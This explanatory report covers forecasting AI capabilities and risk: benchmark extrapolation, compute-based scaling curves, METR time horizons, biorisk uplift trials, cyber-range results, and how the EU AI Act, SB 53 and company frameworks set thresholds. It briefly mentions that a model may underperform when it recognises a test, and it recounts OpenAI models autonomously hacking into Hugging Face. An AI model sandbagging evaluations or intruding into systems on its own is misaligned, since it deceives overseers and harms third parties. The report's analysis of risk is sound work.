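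| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 | 5% |
| 3 | −0.40 | 23% |
| 4 | +0.15 | 61% |
| 5 | +0.70 | 89% |

A straight line through the first two scores gives about 10 percent for the third year, less than half the actual figure, while a line through the third and fourth gives 99 percent for the fifth, which is too high. Forecasters who have seen only the flat early part of the curve have little chance of predicting when it will steepen. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score was 2 percent at first, but o3 raised it to about 25 percent within months of the benchmark's release.

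A rule should therefore extend a measure that has historically moved in a straight line. The capabilities index and the logarithm of the time horizon are both attempts at such a measure. Either scale would still show a jump if the pace of progress really changed, as it did with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

### Predicting scores from compute

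A rule can also predict a score from how a developer built the model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use only training compute. Models with the same compute can get very different scores because developers adapt them differently after the main training. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the attainable score, which 98 percent of models with a given amount of compute don't exceed, rather than the average.

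For each benchmark, they fit the curve

attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀ C)

where C is training compute, y₀ is the lowest score, L is how far the score can rise above that, and a and β control where and how steeply it rises. They don't allow β to be negative, so more compute never lowers the prediction.

To find the 98 percent level, the researchers penalise errors unequally. If a model scores above the curve, the penalty is 0.98 times the gap, and if it scores below, the penalty is 0.02 times the gap. A curve that is 10 points too low for one model therefore gets the same penalty as one that is 10 points too high for 49 models. The curve with the lowest total penalty leaves about 2 percent of models above it. The researchers smooth the penalty slightly to make the fitting easier.

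Fitting a curve to the best score at each level of compute instead would have given a single strange result too much influence. For example, one small model scored 83 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36 percent. The higher score may reflect training aimed at the benchmark, and either way it is weak evidence of what a competent developer should expect.

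To test the curves, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curves to one period, and checked them on the next. Their calibration error is the difference between 98 percent and the share of new models that scored at or below the curve. It averaged 2.2 percentage points across six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a rule that ignored compute and used a single attainable score per benchmark. A more flexible curve did slightly worse, at 2.4 points.

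A useless rule can have a low calibration error. If the attainable score were set at 100 percent for every model, no model could exceed it, so the share at or below it would be 100 percent and the error would be 2 points, lower than the fitted curve's 2.2. The average penalty is more informative because it also counts how far the curve sits above the models' scores. On new models, the penalty was about 21 percent lower for the fitted curve than for the rule without compute, so including compute improves the forecast, though not dramatically.

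Mathematics was the main exception. On the hardest level of MATH, newer models exceeded the old curve more often than expected because developers were getting better results from the same compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) rose from about 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge, it rose only from 15 to 52 percent.

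Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 more open models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The best scores still fell below the old curves on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. That is encouraging for a rule that uses a single feature and no theory of how models learn. But newer models can also stay below a limit because it is too loose, and most regulators need to know more than the highest score a model could reach.

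The tests also covered only levels of compute already in the fitting data, because the researchers wanted to avoid extrapolating. The tests therefore don't show that the curves work for a model that uses more compute than any before it, which is often what regulators worry about most. The forecasts also looked only one period ahead, usually about three months.

The relationship was less consistent for the leading companies' models. In public results for these models, the researchers found that scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but they found no such pattern on the hardest MATH problems or on a mock version of a mathematics competition. A rule based on compute would therefore have worked for some skills and failed for others, and someone choosing the rule's features in advance might not have known which.

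### Extending the time-horizon line

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is the growth of METR's time horizon. In 2025, METR estimated that it had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, based on models released since 2019.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of about 60 minutes. With a doubling time of 207 days, a year contains 365 / 207 = 1.76 doublings, so the forecast for February 2026 is 60 × 2^1.76, or about 204 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, was about 12 hours. The table shows what some other simple rules would have forecast from the same starting point.

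| Rule applied to 60 minutes in February 2025 | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour |
| Add as many minutes as the trend did the year before | 1.7 hours |
| Double every 207 days | 3.4 hours |
| Double every four months | 8 hours |
| *METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6* | *about 12 hours* |

The 207-day rule correctly assumed that the horizon would grow exponentially, and a rule that assumed linear growth would have been even further off. But the growth it predicted was much too slow. Going from 1 hour to 12 takes about 3.6 doublings, twice as many as the rule predicted. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap. With METR's usual error factor of about two, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 could have been as low as six hours, which is still well above the predicted 3.4.

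Some of the miss could come from METR changing its set of tasks in January 2026, since a horizon depends on which tasks the testers use. The 60-minute and 12-hour figures both come from the new set, while the 207-day doubling time came from the old one. The change probably doesn't explain most of the miss, because the rule's forecasts were already too low before January. Starting from 60 minutes in February 2025, the rule gives about two and a half hours for late November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate at the time was nearly five hours.

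The four-month doubling in the table is a fair comparison because it was available in advance. Ho and colleagues note that the paper introducing the time horizon had identified a possible acceleration in 2024, from doubling every seven months to every four. Extrapolating the four-month trend gave a forecast of eight hours, which was within the usual error of the result. But in early 2025, a cautious forecaster had a good reason to prefer the seven-month figure, which was based on six years of models instead of about one.

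Testing the method with slopes fitted later would be unfair. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Applied to 60 minutes in February 2025, that gives about 17 hours a year later, which is closer in proportion to the 12-hour estimate than 3.4 hours is. But the calculation already included most of the models from that year. A panel allowed to revise its forecasts after seeing the results would look just as accurate.

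A wrong slope matters most when a date depends on it. The invented rule for Model K gives the top score for a time horizon of eight hours or more. Starting from 60 minutes in February 2025, the 207-day trend reaches eight hours after three doublings, in November 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. Even though the trend had the right kind of curve, a regulator who had used it to plan when to have new tests ready would have been about nine months late.

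### Extending the capabilities index

Extending the trend in the capabilities index has led to the same problem, but less severely. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models released before September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The line ended up slightly too low. That is a reasonably good result, because they deliberately chose a difficult starting point, just before the first reasoning models came out, and every model that later set a record on the index was a reasoning model.

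The change in pace is clearer in a trend line that can bend. The best fit bends in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after. The difference of 0.34 units a year is about 60 percent of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecast that kept the old slope would fall further behind each year, although a line refitted to all the data would partly adjust as new models arrived.

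Whoever writes a trend rule has to decide how much history to include, which is again a trade-off between bias and variance. A slope fitted to a long history is stable but may describe a period that has ended, while one fitted to a short history adapts quickly but can be thrown off by a few unusual models. Choosing between them means judging whether the recent past is a blip or a new trend, much as a panel has to judge how seriously to take a surprising score.

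Ho and colleagues tried to automate the decision with a test for acceleration, which fits a line with one bend and raises an alarm if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. On simulated data with moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the simulated pace hadn't changed, it still raised an alarm 38 percent of the time on average. It raised no alarm on the real data, where the slope had risen by a factor of 1.95.

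## Do benchmark scores predict real-world danger?

Even if forecasters could predict a benchmark score perfectly, we still wouldn't know what the score means outside the test. Biology is useful for studying this question because forecasters have predicted both how well AI would score on a test of laboratory knowledge and how much it would help people in a real laboratory.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took.

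### Too slow on the test

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The respondents also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising fivefold to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team's score. Most of the experts thought AI was at least five years away from reaching that score.

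The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the same experts gave a median risk estimate of 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. This is hard to reconcile with their slightly higher estimate for the test score, which is worrying mainly because it suggests that AI could give people this kind of help. The difference may just be noise in a small panel, but the experts seem to have inferred a great deal from the score.

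They also thought the danger depended heavily on safeguards outside the model, which tests of a model's knowledge don't measure. Their estimate fell from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

### Too high on the trial

According to METR (2026), o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use the model's knowledge in a laboratory. Scores like this led researchers to test people directly.

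*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. For eight weeks, they worked without guidance on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

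Before the results were known, 77 forecasters had predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts of the share who would complete the core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
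| *Result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off. But the groups were small, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For success with AI, the p-value was 0.065 for virologists against everyone else and 0.24 for superforecasters against all the experts. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups ranked in the same order in just over 75 percent of the samples, so different forecasters might well have produced a different ranking.

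The ranking also depends on what we compare. The virologists' medians imply that AI would make success only a third more likely (40 percent against 30). The superforecasters' medians imply that it would double, and those of the whole panel that it would more than double. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The virologists badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but on this measure they were closest about how much AI would help. (These are ratios of medians, which nobody forecast directly, and the pooled estimate is very uncertain.)

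### What the trial could detect

The 95 percent interval for that pooled estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made the novices slightly worse or more than doubled their chances.

The trial was this imprecise because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but only 6.6 percent of participants without AI succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17 percent.

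The trial is much better evidence about the success rate than about whether AI doubles it. If each person with AI had a 16 percent chance of succeeding, as the superforecasters predicted, about 12 of the 77 should have succeeded. The chance of four or fewer successes would be about 0.4 percent. So even the superforecasters, the best group, almost certainly forecast too high a success rate for novices with AI, but their forecast that AI would double novices' chances could still be right.

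People with AI also got further, even when they didn't finish. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI reached the step than people without it. On growing cells, the easiest core task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that extra progress into success.

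The trial left out other obstacles, though, because it supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world, and recommends running one every six months.

### Would newer models help more?

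Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial using 2026 models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers the best clue to what one might find. It reanalyses the earlier trial using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI.

A reanalysis looked at a task that began with choosing pieces of DNA to join, a computer problem that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21 percent) completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) completed the task.

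The AI's bad advice probably accounts for some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The people who got the first step right may also have been the most capable, in which case correcting everyone's first step wouldn't raise the success rate to 41 percent.

After seeing the trial's result, the panel lowered its expectations. Its median forecast for a repeat with newer models was a success rate with AI of 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. The panel made those forecasts before the reanalysis, and it may have overcorrected if the AI's mistakes were a large part of the problem.

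### What a rule would have got wrong

Suppose a regulator had adopted a simple rule in early 2025 that any model matching top virologists on the test would be presumed to give novices substantial help in the laboratory. The rule would have applied as soon as o3 was scored, while most of the experts still expected no model to reach that level until after 2030. But the regulator would then have overestimated uplift in the trial, as the panel did.

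The experts' errors therefore have no simple correction. Telling them to expect faster progress would have improved their forecasts of the test but worsened their forecasts of the trial. The AI Digest's respondents made a different mistake. They underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its biological risk rating to "high", which a company can do as a precaution, without evidence of uplift in a laboratory.

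The score was misleading partly because the test measures what the AI knows, while a novice has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the right one by hand. The Hindustan Times reports that novices using AI scored 28 percent on the virology test, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent by themselves. Some of that gap may be because the novices used older models. But if people using an AI can score lower than the AI alone on a written test, they could fail to use even more of its knowledge in the lab.

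AI seems to help novices much more with tasks on a computer than with work in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study of eight sets of digital biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Benchmark scores may therefore predict uplift reasonably well on similar digital tasks but poorly in the laboratory.

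Benchmark scores don't closely track the results of tests on people with more training either. Anterola and colleagues list results from Anthropic's own trials, in which people wrote laboratory protocols with and without AI. Protocols written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without AI. With Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under the company's preset warning level of 2. Claude Opus 4.6 was then slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, although its virology score had risen from about 38 to 42 percent. A rule that estimated uplift from the virology score would have predicted an increase. The drop could be noise, because the samples were small, or misleading, because a model may underperform when it recognises a test.

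### How panels turn a score into an estimate of harm

A risk model is meant to link benchmark scores to real-world harm through explicit steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, and pick indicators such as benchmark scores. Experts then use the IDEA protocol to estimate each part at different values of the indicator, and a computer combines the estimates.

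Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as N × P × h. Here is an example with invented numbers. Criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at some kind of cyberattack (N), 2 percent succeed (P), and each success costs the victim $200,000 (h). Expected harm without AI is 10,000 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $40 million a year.

A panel then considers three score levels on a benchmark of hacking tasks and estimates, for each, what would happen if criminals could use a model at that level. In this simplified example, the panel expects any of these models to raise attempts to 12,000 and leave the cost of each success unchanged.

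| Score on hacking tasks | Chance of success | Expected harm | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 2% | $48 million | $8 million |
| 40% to under 70% | 3% | $72 million | $32 million |
| 70% or more | 6% | $144 million | $104 million |

Model K scored 62 percent, so the estimate is that it adds $32 million. If its successor scores 75 percent, the estimate rises to $104 million without anyone reconvening the panel. Any mistake the panel made about the link between score and success will carry over to the estimate for every new model.

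The danger also depends on how a company releases a model, which doesn't change the benchmark score. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers. If only vetted customers could use Model K and the factor were 0.1, the model would add $3.2 million in harm. For a model that anyone could download and modify, the factor could be above 1.

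The experts' uncertainty about each input also accumulates. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 7 (3^√3). Risk modellers usually handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a plausible value for each input, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of results. Anterola and colleagues haven't yet done this for their illustrative cyber estimate of $67.9 billion a year.

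That estimate also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. About $50 billion of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, where the researchers think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain. A benchmark of hacking skill can't measure how much of the added harm defenders will prevent, because the same skill can help them find and fix weaknesses.

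### From uplift to epidemics

Righetti, who later helped to run the laboratory trial, made a similar conversion for biology in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starting from uplift instead of a test score. Righetti considers a case in which AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a separate study of how an attack might work also gives significant results. Using historical cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events, Righetti concludes that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

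He equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, but every forecast was highly uncertain.

An error in the uplift figure would carry through this conversion into the risk estimate. The 77 forecasters expected AI to raise success in the laboratory trial by 15 percentage points. If epidemic risk rose in proportion to uplift, that would add about 0.75 percentage points to the annual risk, while the trial's observed result would add nothing. The trial's tasks differed from synthesising influenza, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a careful model of terrorism can still be badly wrong if its first input comes from a panel that misjudged uplift.

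Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to make a similar conversion. The median forecast of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found 25 percent success with AI and 5 percent without it. That is an increase of 0.4 percentage points for an uplift of 20 points, compared with Righetti's 0.5 for an uplift of 10. The two estimates are fairly close, although the forecasters considered any human-caused outbreak, including a laboratory accident, while Righetti considered only lone terrorists.

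The baseline of 0.3 percent is more puzzling because it is the same as in the earlier survey, whose experts had said that the risk would be 1.5 percent once AI matched the top virologists' score. By the time of the trial survey, o3 had reached that score. The panels had different make-ups and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that a panel's forecast of the risk if AI reaches a given score may be a poor guide to what forecasters will believe after AI reaches it.

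### Why biology has no numerical threshold

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a threshold for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was insufficient. A usable indicator would have to leave room for future models to score higher, have outside validation, and cover the whole path from an idea to an attack. They found no biological test that does all three. Models have already reached the top of some tests of planning knowledge. They can still improve on the virology test, but it covers only part of the path. Anthropic's trials cover more of the path, but outsiders can't repeat them.

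The whole path matters because an attacker has to get through every stage. A hypothetical attack might have three stages, with success rates of 20, 5 and 10 percent, where the first depends mainly on information and the other two on materials and practised skill. The overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent. If AI raises the first stage to 80 percent, the overall chance becomes 0.4 percent. Even perfect information can't raise it above 0.5 percent, because that is the chance of getting through the other two stages. Scores on a test of information could therefore keep rising after the danger had almost stopped rising.

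This is less reassuring if a stage has more than one route through it. If the second stage has two independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 percent, and the overall limit almost doubles. Anterola and colleagues also warn that specialised design software and laboratory automation are weakening the physical barriers. If a rule treated those barriers as fixed, its scores would not reflect that change.

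The larger problem is that experts have to imagine all three inputs to the formula, because there is no data to check them against. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the researchers treat their modern base rate as effectively zero, and nobody has observed how often such an attack succeeds or how many people it would kill.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a threshold might look like once better estimates exist. Experts would estimate uplift separately for each stage, and a simulation would combine their answers. The threshold might trigger stronger safeguards if AI more than doubled the overall chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulated results, and if the gain came from the stages that are hardest today. Nobody has yet collected those estimates across companies, so the threshold can't be applied yet, but it does indicate what to measure next.

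### Cyber scores were a better warning

Hacking tests are closer to the danger they are meant to measure. An AI in a simulated network carries out the attack itself, using software much as it would on a real network, so its knowledge doesn't have to pass through a novice's hands. Anterola and colleagues give these results for the 32-step corporate attack mentioned earlier:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
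|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o's average comes from runs with a tenth of the computing budget. A rule that counted only complete attacks would have given a score of zero until April 2026, while the average number of steps had been rising for more than a year. The last two models have the same average but different numbers of complete attacks. With ten runs each, that difference could easily be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for 2 complete attacks in 10 runs is about 3 to 56 percent.

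The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. The intrusion came three months after the first complete attacks on the simulated network. It showed that the ability wasn't confined to simulations, but one incident can't establish how often a given score leads to an attack. Dangerous biological capabilities have had no comparable real-world confirmation.

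The intrusion also exposed a weakness in the expected-harm formula. Anterola and colleagues apply it to misuse, where AI helps a person cause harm, so they base the number of attempts largely on the number of attackers. They acknowledge that if AI systems operate on their own, the number of attacks may depend on the AI's abilities instead. Because this incident had no human attacker, a risk model could have had the right success rate and still missed it.

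Cyber forecasters also have regular data on losses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel predicted the losses that victims of cyber-enabled crime would report to the FBI. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

A simple rule that assumes losses will keep growing exponentially gives different figures from both forecasts. Losses roughly doubled in three years, so at that rate they would double twice more by 2031, to about $87 billion. For 2026, the rule gives about $27 billion and the panel forecast $25 billion or $31 billion, depending on AI progress, so the 2026 result is unlikely to show which method is better. The difference should be much clearer by 2031. But the losses include frauds that involve no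 AI, so even a perfect forecast of the total wouldn't show how much AI had added.

### Can anyone check these probabilities?

The same panel estimated the chance of a global AI-related catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median estimate was 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. There are no past cases to compare these numbers with.

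AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can justify a probability with past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physics. Human extinction from AI has neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory, so putting a number on it can make a guess look like a measurement. The essay adds that a government imposing burdensome rules owes people an explanation they can reasonably accept.

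The essay is about extinction and doesn't reject forecasting in general. One of its authors advises the panel that produced the figures above. Epidemics and terrorist attacks have some precedents, so the objection is weaker for the biological estimates. It still applies, because Anterola and colleagues concede that no one can validate their biological inputs against attacks that have never happened.

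*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* replies that numbers make wrong predictions easier to spot. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in cyber damage and losses barely change, the modelers will have to explain why. Had they predicted only a "significant" rise, they could claim to be right after almost any increase. Breaking a risk into parts also helps experts see whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the harm.

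This reply works well for cyber, where losses appear every year. In biology, forecasters can check only intermediate results, which may not resolve much of their disagreement. Before the laboratory trial, the middle half of the forecasters put the chance of a major outbreak between 0.005 and 1 percent, a factor of 200. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the middle half still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent.

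Learning the result moved the median forecast only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasts moved much closer together, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, and that alone can make forecasts converge.

A government still has to decide what to do, and it can sometimes do so even when the probability is very uncertain. Suppose a safeguard would reliably prevent the outbreak. If a missed warning is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for acting described earlier is about 0.001 percent, and everyone in the middle half of the panel should support the safeguard despite their disagreement. If a missed warning is only 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off is about 0.1 percent, and the forecasters would be on both sides of it. Combining their answers more carefully would not show which side was right.

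## How do laws and company safety frameworks divide the decision between rule and judgement?

Legislators use training compute to decide which models a law covers, then leave officials or the developer to judge how dangerous each model is. They have mostly avoided writing a probability of harm into law. AI companies assess danger directly under their own safety frameworks, and they have increasingly relied on judgement instead of a test score to do so.

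### The EU's presumption

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing the models and reducing serious risks. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this group. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that the model will reach it.

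Under Article 52, the developer can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. A developer whose model meets the compute figure therefore has to make the case for an exception, and officials decide whether to accept it.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists several of these criteria, including the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost, time and energy of training, benchmark results, and reach in the EU market, for which one marker is 10,000 registered business users. The annex attaches no weights to them. An official goes through a fixed list and then makes an overall judgement, much as assessors do when they use structured professional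 judgement to rate someone's risk of violence. Those assessors' overall ratings were about as accurate as adding up the factors, so the Commission might learn something by calculating a total as well.

A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose systemic risk even though it meets no numerical threshold. The panel can't designate the model, and an alert followed by a Commission decision will take longer than a reviewer asking for more tests. But the burden of proof is sensible if missed warnings are worse than false alarms, because experts can push for a model's inclusion and a developer has to justify its removal.

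### California's two tests

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU figure. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, including publishing and following a safety framework.

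Here is how the two laws would treat Model K and three other imaginary models:

| Model | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Model K: 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | presumed to pose systemic risk | not covered |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developer's revenue $50 million | presumed to pose systemic risk | lighter duties |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developer's revenue $5 billion | presumed to pose systemic risk | full duties |
| 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 75% on hacking tasks | covered only if the Commission designates it | not covered |

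The last model may well be the most dangerous of the four. In Europe, the panel could raise an alert and use the hacking score as evidence, but SB 53 provides no equivalent power.

The revenue test spares small companies some work, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. In a report for California's governor a few months before SB 53 became law, Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against thresholds based on general features of a company. Small developers can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and such thresholds can also cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids the second problem because a company has to meet the compute threshold first, but a small company with a very powerful model still has lighter duties.

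SB 53 selects companies by a fixed rule, and neither of the rule's two tests measures danger. According to Anterola and colleagues, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Each large developer judges whether its own model poses such a risk, using capability thresholds it sets itself.

### Compute as a first filter

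Compute has practical advantages as a threshold for selecting companies. Bommasani and colleagues compare possible thresholds by how early they can be measured, how hard they are to measure, and whether outsiders can verify them. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, using fairly well-established methods, and data centre operators may be able to confirm it. Test results are available only after development, and user numbers only after release.

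Compute is a much weaker measure of risk. Different kinds of model, such as those for text and images, need very different amounts, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. Developers also increasingly use compute when a model answers a question, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count this. Training one model on another's output makes the relevant compute even harder to count. Compute also doesn't reflect how widely people use the model. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't use compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy initial filter for finding developers that deserve closer scrutiny.

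Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 10 of which are dangerous, and a full expert review costs $500,000 per model. Reviewing all of them would cost $100 million. If a compute filter selects 40 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, reviewing those costs $20 million. Selecting the 31 harmless models does little harm beyond the cost of review, because reviewers can clear them. Missing the tenth dangerous model is a bigger problem, because no reviewer will look at it.

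A first filter should therefore be set low, and experts need a way to add models it misses. The EU's lower threshold and its panel meet these conditions better than SB 53 does. They could still fail if the panel never learns about a small model or if the Commission is slow to act.

### A rule for the pace of AI research

Compute is even less useful for recognising when AI has started to speed up AI research, because the danger lies in how fast later models improve. Google DeepMind's threshold is met if AI progress accelerates "substantially" from historical rates after the company uses a model for AI development. OpenAI's is met if, for several months, improvements as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 take a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

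Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which it defines as two years of ordinary progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is a factor of 9. A doubled pace would mean a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all three companies: at least five times the normal pace of progress for at least three months. Five times the pace for three months produces 15 months of progress, and twice the pace for a year produces 24, so both add 12 months beyond the usual amount. They chose the faster version because triggering it takes a more capable AI, so all three companies should be able to accept it as a minimum.

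The rule measures progress with a capabilities index, using the formula

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the scores of an earlier and a later model from the same company, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. The result is a gain in points per year. It triggers if r is at least five times the baseline rate, r₀, and the models came out at least three months apart.

The researchers tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out only 61 days earlier, so they used the one before that, Claude Opus 4.5. The baseline was the gain between two older models.

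| | Earlier model | Later model | Gain | Days apart | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Claude 3 Opus, 122 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 138 | 16 | 357 | 16.36 |
| Test | Claude Opus 4.5, 145 | Claude Mythos Preview, 161 | 16 | 134 | 43.58 |

The ratio is 43.58 / 16.36, or about 2.66, so the rule doesn't trigger. Both gains are 16 points, so Anthropic made the same progress in 134 days as it had previously made in 357. Claude Mythos Preview would have needed to gain about 30 points, for a score of 175, to trigger the rule.

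The researchers read the scores off a chart in Anthropic's system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. If both of the newer scores were wrong by a point, the ratio could range from about 2.3 to 3.0, which wouldn't change the decision. The scores come from Anthropic's own selection of benchmarks, so they can't be compared with Epoch AI's public index.

The choice of comparison matters more than the reading error. Using Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 152, would have raised the ratio to 3.29. Anthropic estimated that the trend had steepened by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on which model it treated as the start of the faster period. Unless a rule specifies the comparison in advance, an analyst could choose the starting point after seeing the data and report almost any result in that range.

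It also has to keep the baseline period fixed. If the baseline included each new year, a steady acceleration would raise r₀ as well, and the ratio might never reach five.

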